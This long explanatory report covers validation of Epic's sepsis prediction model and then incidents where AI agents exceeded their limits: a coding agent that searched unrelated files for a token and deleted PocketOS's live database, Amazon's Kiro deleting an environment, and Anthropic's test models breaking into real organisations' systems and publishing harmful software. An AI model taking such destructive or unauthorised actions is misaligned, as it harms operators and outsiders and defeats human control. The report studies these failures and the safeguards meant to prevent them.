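Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that weights each item of information in a patient's record and combines the results into a score, here from 0 to 100. The penalty discourages large weights, so that the formula does not fit too closely to the patients it was built on. The software recalculated the score about every 15 minutes during a patient's stay.

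Each hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert. A low threshold catches more cases of sepsis but produces more false alarms. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). At one hospital described in Aquino's CAP Today article, *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, alerts popped up at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards, and a doctor recalled that "Everybody got pop-up fatigue." Epic had told this hospital in a report that 16 percent of alerts would be right at a threshold of 4, so its staff had reason to expect mostly false alarms.

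Epic's documentation gave the model's accuracy as an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The measure covers all possible thresholds, so it does not depend on which one a hospital chooses.

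### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence to use the model. Karandeep Singh, a researcher there, chaired a committee that oversaw the health system's use of machine learning. He became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nobody independent of Epic had validated its sepsis model.

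Singh was the senior researcher on *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 percent.

The AUC was 0.63, so the model's advantage over guessing was half of what the lowest AUC in Epic's range implied. At a threshold of 6, which Michigan Medicine had chosen from Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it caught, was 33 percent. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis.

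For 1,000 hospital stays, these counts work out as follows, with small roundings so that the totals agree.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they assessed each patient only after the first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, to find those who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments for each case.

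The table does not show whether an alert would have given staff new information. Of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged, about 17 received timely antibiotics, which the researchers defined as no later than three hours after the onset of sepsis. The model could have helped with the other 5. Of the 44 patients it missed, about 26 received timely antibiotics anyway and 18 did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics, for whom a warning would have been most useful.

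The model could have harmed patients if staff grew tired of alerts and ignored a correct one, or took the absence of an alert as reassurance. Wong and colleagues did not measure either effect, and they did not show that the model harmed anyone. A hospital that knew these figures could have switched the model off. For every 1,000 stays, this would have spared staff 159 false alarms and given up a possible benefit to about 5 patients. Some hospitals might reasonably have kept it on, since a death is much worse than an unnecessary assessment, but they would have known how much benefit to expect from the extra work.

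Any hospital that ran the model could in principle have done the same test, because its own records contained most of the data needed. But the test required staff who could extract and analyse tens of thousands of records, and many hospitals have none.

### What counted as sepsis, and when

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan set-up "hypothetical" and objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, when a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses better. Epic also said that each health system has to tune the model before using it, that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients (5 per 1,000 stays) whom staff might otherwise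 have missed.

The choice of threshold does not explain the result, because changing it would not have changed the AUC. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases and would have missed more.

The stronger explanation for the gap is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh argued that billing practices vary too much between hospitals for this to be reliable. Wong and colleagues used federal surveillance criteria, and accepted a diagnosis code only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

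The model's measured performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken. Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020 and calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the model's later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
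| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before anyone had begun to treat the patient or order tests for sepsis, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, apparently because it used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. The alert may be correct, but it reaches someone who is already treating the patient. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

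The bottom row may somewhat understate the model's performance, because an early cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient. Still, staff need a warning before they have noticed the problem themselves, so the last two rows are a better guide to the model's usefulness than the first. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model in two county emergency departments and found similarly weak performance, with a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes.

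Epic's reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 was apparently correct for its own definition of sepsis, unlike Boeing's manual entry on the AOA Disagree alert, which described a feature that did not work on most aircraft. But a hospital could have read both the figure and the definition without realising how much lower the AUC would be for warnings that arrived in time to help. Epic was better placed to see this because it had chosen the definition and knew that antibiotics were among the predictors.

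Better accuracy figures would also not show whether patients benefit. Epic pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, knew of only one study that had found a possible improvement in outcomes with this model, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues. They considered it prone to bias, partly because it identified patients by billing codes. Staff who pay more attention to sepsis may also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no additional patient survives.

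### The revised model

Epic's second version, released in 2022, addresses several of these criticisms. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed set of weights, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. It also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires organ dysfunction around the time that staff suspect an infection.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had trained the model on its own data. To compare the systems fairly, they found, for each system, the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

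| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the results matched the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the warnings that came before clinicians had recognised sepsis.

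False alarms remain common. The Michigan figures imply that for every 1,000 encounters, the new model would correctly flag about 25 of 41 patients with sepsis and raise about 163 false alarms. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2021, because the new study also included emergency visits and defined sepsis differently. But they suggest that the model would find a much larger share of cases than before, with about as many false alarms.

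The thresholds in the table are a good argument for *local validation*, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, probably far fewer. The developer also advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Under this advice, 30 percent of Michigan's patients with sepsis had no reliable score before they became septic, compared with 10 percent of Emory's. A hospital would have to check how quickly its own laboratory works to know which figure is closer to its own.

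Dutta and colleagues ran such a check at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, before deciding whether to use the new model. For about five and a half months in 2024, the software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, and 0.85 with a federal surveillance definition. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model detected 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. It also flagged more than a fifth of all patients, and 11 percent of those alerts were correct.

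Timing was largely no longer a problem. The AUC did not fall when the researchers kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so cases that nobody treated do not appear in either study. Singh's complaint about the original model, that clinicians miss sepsis, therefore still applies to how researchers evaluate its successor.

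In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, and 95 had moved to the new one. The Michigan result had been public for four years by then, so the remaining users had almost certainly been warned. Some may have had evidence that the old model worked tolerably well for them, since its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the four-system study. Others may never have measured its performance on their own patients.

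### How many hospitals check

The best evidence on local validation comes from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 79 percent had models from the company that supplied their records software, as is the case with Epic's sepsis model.

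Of the hospitals that used such models, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44 percent had evaluated them for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models whose accuracy they had not checked locally. The true share of poorly understood models may be higher, because the hospitals reported on themselves and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful silent trial to a brief look at a few alerts.

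Hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models of their own. Checking takes money and analysts, so the hospitals least able to test a model depend most on what the developer tells them. They cannot safely rely on a richer hospital's results either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. For the same reason, the instructions for use that some laws require from developers can help a hospital choose a model but cannot replace a test on its own patients.

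Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to report checking them locally than those that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative models as less risky. For example, a scheduling model that wrongly predicts certain patients will miss appointments could make it harder for them to see a doctor.

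*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the US government's health technology office, reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI within their records software in 2024, up from 66 percent the year before. Most of these hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias, and most also monitored them after installation.

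Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals, and customers of the leading records vendor, remained more likely to evaluate models locally, according to *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*. Many of the others do not use predictive AI yet. In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86 percent of those in a health system, according to Healthcare Dive. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, and billing was among the uses that hospitals had been less likely to check in 2023.

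## PocketOS and Amazon: credentials that allowed more than engineers believed

AI agents at PocketOS, a small software company, and at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had more access than engineers believed. In April 2026 an agent deleted PocketOS's live database using a credential the company had created to manage web addresses. Four months earlier, an agent at AWS had interrupted a tool that customers use to track their spending. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Both agents used valid credentials, so the services they called accepted their requests.

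### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It rents servers and storage from the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it after contacting a lawyer, while three months of data were still missing. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main steps.

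The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the software used for testing. Customers use a separate copy, called *production*.

The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. It needed an access token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent used the token to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's server carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

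According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The volume was the production one, and Railway stored the database's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Neither he nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging came to send a production volume's identifier.

Crane's account implies that the agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026. Writing on a Saturday, he says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and he identifies 23 April as the day before the incident. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) correctly dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April but mistakenly calls Sunday the day after the incident.

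On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, which let the firms work again, but with large gaps in their records. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system went on billing them.

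Railway recovered the data over the weekend, after it had been unavailable for about two days. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, though the message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated Monday, perhaps because of a time difference. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed. But Crane had publicly tagged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and Crane's post quotes a reply. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Since the restoration itself was quick, most of the delay must have come before anyone with the right knowledge worked on the problem.

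### What Crane, the agent and Railway did not know

Crane writes that PocketOS "had no idea" the token could delete anything and would never have stored it otherwise. He also seems to have learned only afterwards where Railway kept the backups. Railway had disclosed this in the caveats at the bottom of its *Backups* documentation page: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." In a later version of the page, Railway warns more clearly that backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume itself.

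Crane also did not know, when he wrote that the data was gone, that Railway keeps separate off-site copies of customers' data in case a data centre fails. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. The dashboard may have misled Railway's support staff too, which would help to explain the 30 hours, but Railway has not said so.

His statement about the token is believable, since taking a token out of a file takes almost no effort, but anyone would say the same after such a loss. Many engineers know that a key is powerful and leave it on a disk anyway because they do not expect anybody to look for it. PocketOS would have had to recognise both that the token was powerful and that an agent trying to solve a problem might search unrelated files for a token.

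When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. It had neither checked whether staging and production shared a volume nor read Railway's documentation on the subject, it said. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so the explanation may be plausible without being the real cause of the command. The command itself is better evidence, but it is consistent with either a mistaken assumption about staging or a failure to distinguish the two environments at all.

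Crane stresses that written rules had forbidden the deletion. The rule that the agent quoted back to him prohibits destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting storage at a hosting company is not a git command, so read literally, the rule did not apply. Crane says that PocketOS's own project rules failed too. A better-worded rule might have helped, but such rules are only text that the model receives along with its task. They make a forbidden action less likely, whereas a token without permission to delete storage would have made the deletion impossible.

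Railway's chief executive, Cooper, first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes a suite of such tests for Railway's own AI assistant. If Cooper meant those, they could not have covered PocketOS's agent, which belonged to a customer and sent its command straight to the API.

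But Railway as a company did know about the underlying weakness. It waited 48 hours before destroying the data when a person deleted a volume from the dashboard, but destroyed it immediately when a program sent the same instruction through the API. So somebody at Railway had already recognised accidental deletion as a hazard and protected one of the two routes. Cooper told ABC that all the improvements he had so far discussed with Crane were already in development before the incident. He also called the agent's route a "legacy endpoint", which makes it sound obscure, but Railway's *Changelog #0288*, which announced the repair, describes the gap as affecting volume deletions over its API generally, and Railway recommends that API to customers who want to automate their work.

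### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane claims that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited authority. Abdelwahab answers that "the right scope existed", but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and steered people towards more access than they needed.

Railway is right about environments. A copy of its *Public API Reference* from January 2026, three months before the deletion, describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. The same page warns that a token tied to a personal account can reach "all your resources". Anyone at PocketOS who had read that page would have had good reason to suspect that the domain token could do more than manage domains.

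The form for creating a token was less helpful. According to Railway's *Public API*, a user who picks "No workspace" from a menu receives an account token, the broadest kind. A workspace is a group of projects, and an account token gives access to all of the user's projects, but a hurried engineer could easily take "No workspace" to mean access to none.

Crane is right that Railway did not let customers limit a token to particular operations, such as reading data or managing domains. Before the incident, a customer called mariocodesforfun had asked for a read-only token in *API Token Read Only Access* and learned that tokens inherit their user's access.

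A project token also probably could not have done PocketOS's job. Around March 2026 a customer, seanbnu, asked in *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain* why an attempt to add a custom domain kept failing. Another customer replied that project tokens cannot attach custom domains because this requires account-level permissions. A project token could still have done harm. In September 2026 0xsikipon complained in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create and delete volumes but not rename them.

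| Token | Where it works | Could it manage custom domains? | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account | Yes | Yes |
| Workspace | One group of projects | Unclear | Presumably, if the volume was in that group |
| Project, for production | The production environment | No, according to a customer | Yes, according to a customer |
| Project, for staging | The staging environment | No, according to a customer | No |

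The last two rows come from customers' forum posts, one written five months after the deletion, so they may not be exactly right for April. If they are roughly right, any token that could manage PocketOS's live domains could also have deleted its live database, and Abdelwahab's "right scope" did not exist for this task. Railway also offers a fourth kind of access with finer permissions, but designed it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

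Customers who wanted tokens with narrow permissions had run into trouble before. About two years earlier, a customer called pascal wrote in *API key with restricted scope?* that he or she could not get a project token to work. One reply recommended an account token instead, which most people would presumably have used. Pascal kept trying and found that project tokens needed a different request header, which Railway had not documented. Pascal wrote the missing instructions, and Railway added them to its documentation.

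PocketOS could still have protected itself if it had understood what the token allowed. It could have revoked the token after each use, kept it in a password manager, or run the agent on a machine that did not hold it. These precautions are easy, but an engineer would see little reason to take them for a web domain token, which does not look dangerous.

### How a delay protects operators who do not know

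Railway now gives owners 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the API, as it already did for deletions made on the dashboard. It also delays deleting the backups. An agent that repeated the PocketOS command today would still take the database offline, but the owner could restore it. The recovery period is a *safe default*, a limit on harm that applies unless somebody deliberately removes it.

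With such a delay in place, Crane would only have had to notice that his database was gone, without knowing beforehand how much the token allowed, that it was in a file, or where Railway kept the backups. Nobody had noticed the surplus access, but the loss of a production database is obvious almost immediately, and Crane complained to Railway within ten minutes. The delay also works regardless of who sent the command, much like the automatic exposure limit that Knight Capital lacked.

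Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would prevent the outage as well as the loss. But many customers use the API so that their scripts can run without a person present, and a compulsory text message would break those scripts, while a delay lets them run as before.

A database deleted at five on a Friday afternoon is gone for good 48 hours later, at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. PocketOS's customers noticed because they rent out cars on Saturdays. A firm that lost an archive it opens once a month might notice too late, although Railway emails the owner a link for restoring a deleted volume, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*.

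The delay also covers only one kind of destruction. In May 2026 another customer, docrocket-mad, lost the bookings and financial records of a children's education business through a command inside the database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The volume was intact, so Railway's system had nothing to restore. The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received, but was told that the two cases were "very different scenarios" and that the safeguards did not apply. The customer replied that the post had arguably made Railway's protection seem broader than it was. Operators can be wrong about safeguards as well as credentials, and someone who relies on protection they do not have may take fewer backups.

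A delay also would not have helped if the PocketOS agent had used the token to read customers' records and post them publicly, because it cannot undo the copying of data. To prevent harms like that, an operator still needs to restrict the credential, which means finding out what it allows. There are methods for mapping this in advance.

Railway had still not made such restrictions easy by August 2026. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token because an agent might delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway did not have one. It suggested telling the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, the sort of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS. It also pointed to a connection that Railway built for AI tools, with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of operations. Abdelwahab claims that with this connection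 "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because PocketOS's agent went looking for a token when it needed one, and an agent with the approved connection could do the same if an old token were still on the machine.

### The Cost Explorer interruption at Amazon

The Amazon case involved a much larger company and less damage. AWS rents computing power and storage to other businesses, and its Cost Explorer service shows them what they spend. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal.

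According to the newspaper, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

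Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told The Stack that the engineer had been using a *role* (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) that was broader than expected. Amazon argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

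Amazon called Kiro's involvement a "coincidence", so both sides agree that it was involved. They also agree that the permissions were too wide. Amazon does not say who had expected narrower permissions. A role's permissions are written into its configuration, so somebody at AWS could have looked them up before the engineer started. As at PocketOS, the information was on record, but the person who relied on the permissions apparently had not checked it.

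### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the interruption is true in the sense that AWS will delete an environment for anyone whose role allows it, whether the command comes from Kiro, a script or an engineer. But the three are not equally likely to send that command. An engineer fixing a fault in a live service would probably not start by deleting the environment. If only engineers had used the role, it might have stayed too broad for years without causing harm.

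According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of mistakes per change for people and for agents, on changes of similar difficulty, and the severity of each mistake.

In the Financial Times's *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. An agent therefore also receives any permissions the engineer has but does not need. The organisation made that decision, and the engineer who ran Kiro that day may have had no say in it. Commenting on PocketOS in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argued that each agent should instead have its own account,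 with only the permissions its work requires. His company sells security products, but the advice is ordinary least privilege. If Kiro had run under a narrow account of its own, the engineer's overly broad role would not have mattered.

The employees also said that the engineers in both incidents had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. If the faulty role let its holder skip the approval, an engineer typing commands could have skipped it too, and Amazon's argument holds. If AWS did not require approval for changes an agent made, its use of AI had removed a check that applied to people. Neither account shows which was the case. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which would make sense either way. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by agents.

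Amazon's explanation has another gap. The company says that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default and that users configure what it may do. This is also a safe default, and it should have stopped the deletion however broad the role was. Either somebody had switched the requests off, or Kiro asked and the engineer agreed. The phrase "without intervention" suggests that the requests were off, in which case the engineer made two mistakes, only one of which concerned access. If the engineer instead approved the plan without realising that it would take a live service offline, that was a different mistake, which a warning about the role's permissions might have prevented. Railway's delay is more reliable in this respect because Railway applies it on its own servers and the customer does not have to configure anything.

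"User error" and "AI error" therefore each accurately describe part of what happened. The label matters mostly because "user error" suggests training engineers and correcting the role, while "AI error" suggests restricting the agent. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an obvious reason to prefer "user error". The employees' motives are harder to judge because they were anonymous. Amazon's wording fits what James Reason called the person approach, since it traces the interruption to one engineer's permissions, although the new peer review rule is a change to the system.

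The dispute came up again in March 2026, after several outages at Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The note's contributing factors also included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) relays a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that its systems had allowed a user's error to spread further than it should have. Because the note concerned the retail business, it cannot show what caused the AWS interruption. But it shows that some people inside Amazon considered AI-assisted changes a risk in their own right, which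 is hard to reconcile with calling Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

Amazon calls the December interruption "brief", while the Financial Times's sources say it lasted 13 hours. Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that there was a second incident, but in its public rebuttal it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident was confined to an internal system. Amazon wrote an internal review of the Cost Explorer interruption, which may record whether Kiro asked for authorisation and why nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon has not published the review, and by The Stack's count the company releases only about one full outage review a year.

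## Anthropic's security tests: an internet connection the company did not know about

Before Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. In 2026 some of the machines in these tests had an internet connection, although Anthropic believed they had none and had told the models so. In four incidents, Claude models went outside the exercise and got into the systems of real organisations. Unlike PocketOS and the hospitals, which had bought their AI from somebody else, Anthropic had built these models itself, but it was also wrong about what they could reach.

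### How Anthropic and Irregular arranged the tests

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine on the network. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, built the exercises, set up the network and operated the machines, but Anthropic wrote the prompt that told the model what it could reach.

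One exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm access sensitive data in the firm's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically runs thousands of such simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to run them.

Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure what they could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. It did not list which systems were off limits, presumably because nobody expected the model to be able to reach any outside the simulation.

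### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that one company thought the tests would have internet access and the other thought they would not, whereas if neither knew about the connection, both wrongly believed there was none. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) originally described the cause differently, then ran a correction that attributed it to a misunderstanding.

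Irregular's own account does not make clear how the tests came to have internet access. The company says that access was "unintentionally made available", which sounds like a wrong setting. But it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it promises to document each exercise's setup with its customers to prevent "future misunderstandings". OpenAI, another customer, says that Irregular meant its tests to be isolated and that a misconfiguration connected them. These statements would all be true if Irregular's environments could run with or without internet access and nobody had written down which setting a particular test required. Neither company has confirmed this, and Irregular does not say who left the access on.

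METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be able to find out. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. If it began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September, it will run until early November.

The two explanations call for different long-term remedies, but the same check would have revealed either problem. Before a test, an engineer could have tried to open a public website from the test machines. The check would have had to include the target machines, because in one exercise the model reached the internet through them. Anthropic lists carefully validating all internet connections among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Both companies could have done this, but apparently each relied on the other or on the design.

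### What happened to outside organisations

Three of the four incidents each involved a single test run. The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, all against the same company, and the table describes the most aggressive of them.

| Model | Consequence for outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |
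| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a company's live service, downloaded user records and deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | The model identified a real company and stopped |

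The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and none of those in the table ended because a person stepped in. The harmful software stayed online for about an hour before the public library that hosted it removed it automatically. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to inspect it, so ordinary users seem to have avoided harm by luck.

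### How the false statement affected the models

Anthropic stated its mistaken belief about the network in the prompt, and two of the models interpreted what they found in light of it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. When outside security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. The internal research model ran experiments to find out whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

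The sentence explains much less about the other two incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website. The site belonged to a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model treated the company as part of the exercise because it could reach the site. Irregular had checked the fictional name against existing companies when it built the exercise, but missed a little-known web domain. The early Opus 4.6 assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise, and never described its surroundings as simulated.

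For these two models, the missing list of permitted systems probably mattered more than the false statement about the internet. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic describes replaying a critical moment of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes to the model's input. With the input unchanged, the model took some action against the real company in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

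Anthropic could have included such a prohibition in the original prompt without knowing about the connection. Anthropic said in its July report that this would probably have kept the models off the internet, but a later experiment with Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt that. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. The harmful actions in these incidents came dozens to thousands of steps after the prompt, so a rule stated once at the beginning might have had little effect by then.

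Anthropic was also wrong about whether its models could stop. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and used a command to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. If the command had worked the first time, the incident would almost certainly not have happened. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with a working exit, and the model always took the exit within four steps of losing its target.

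### How Anthropic found the incidents

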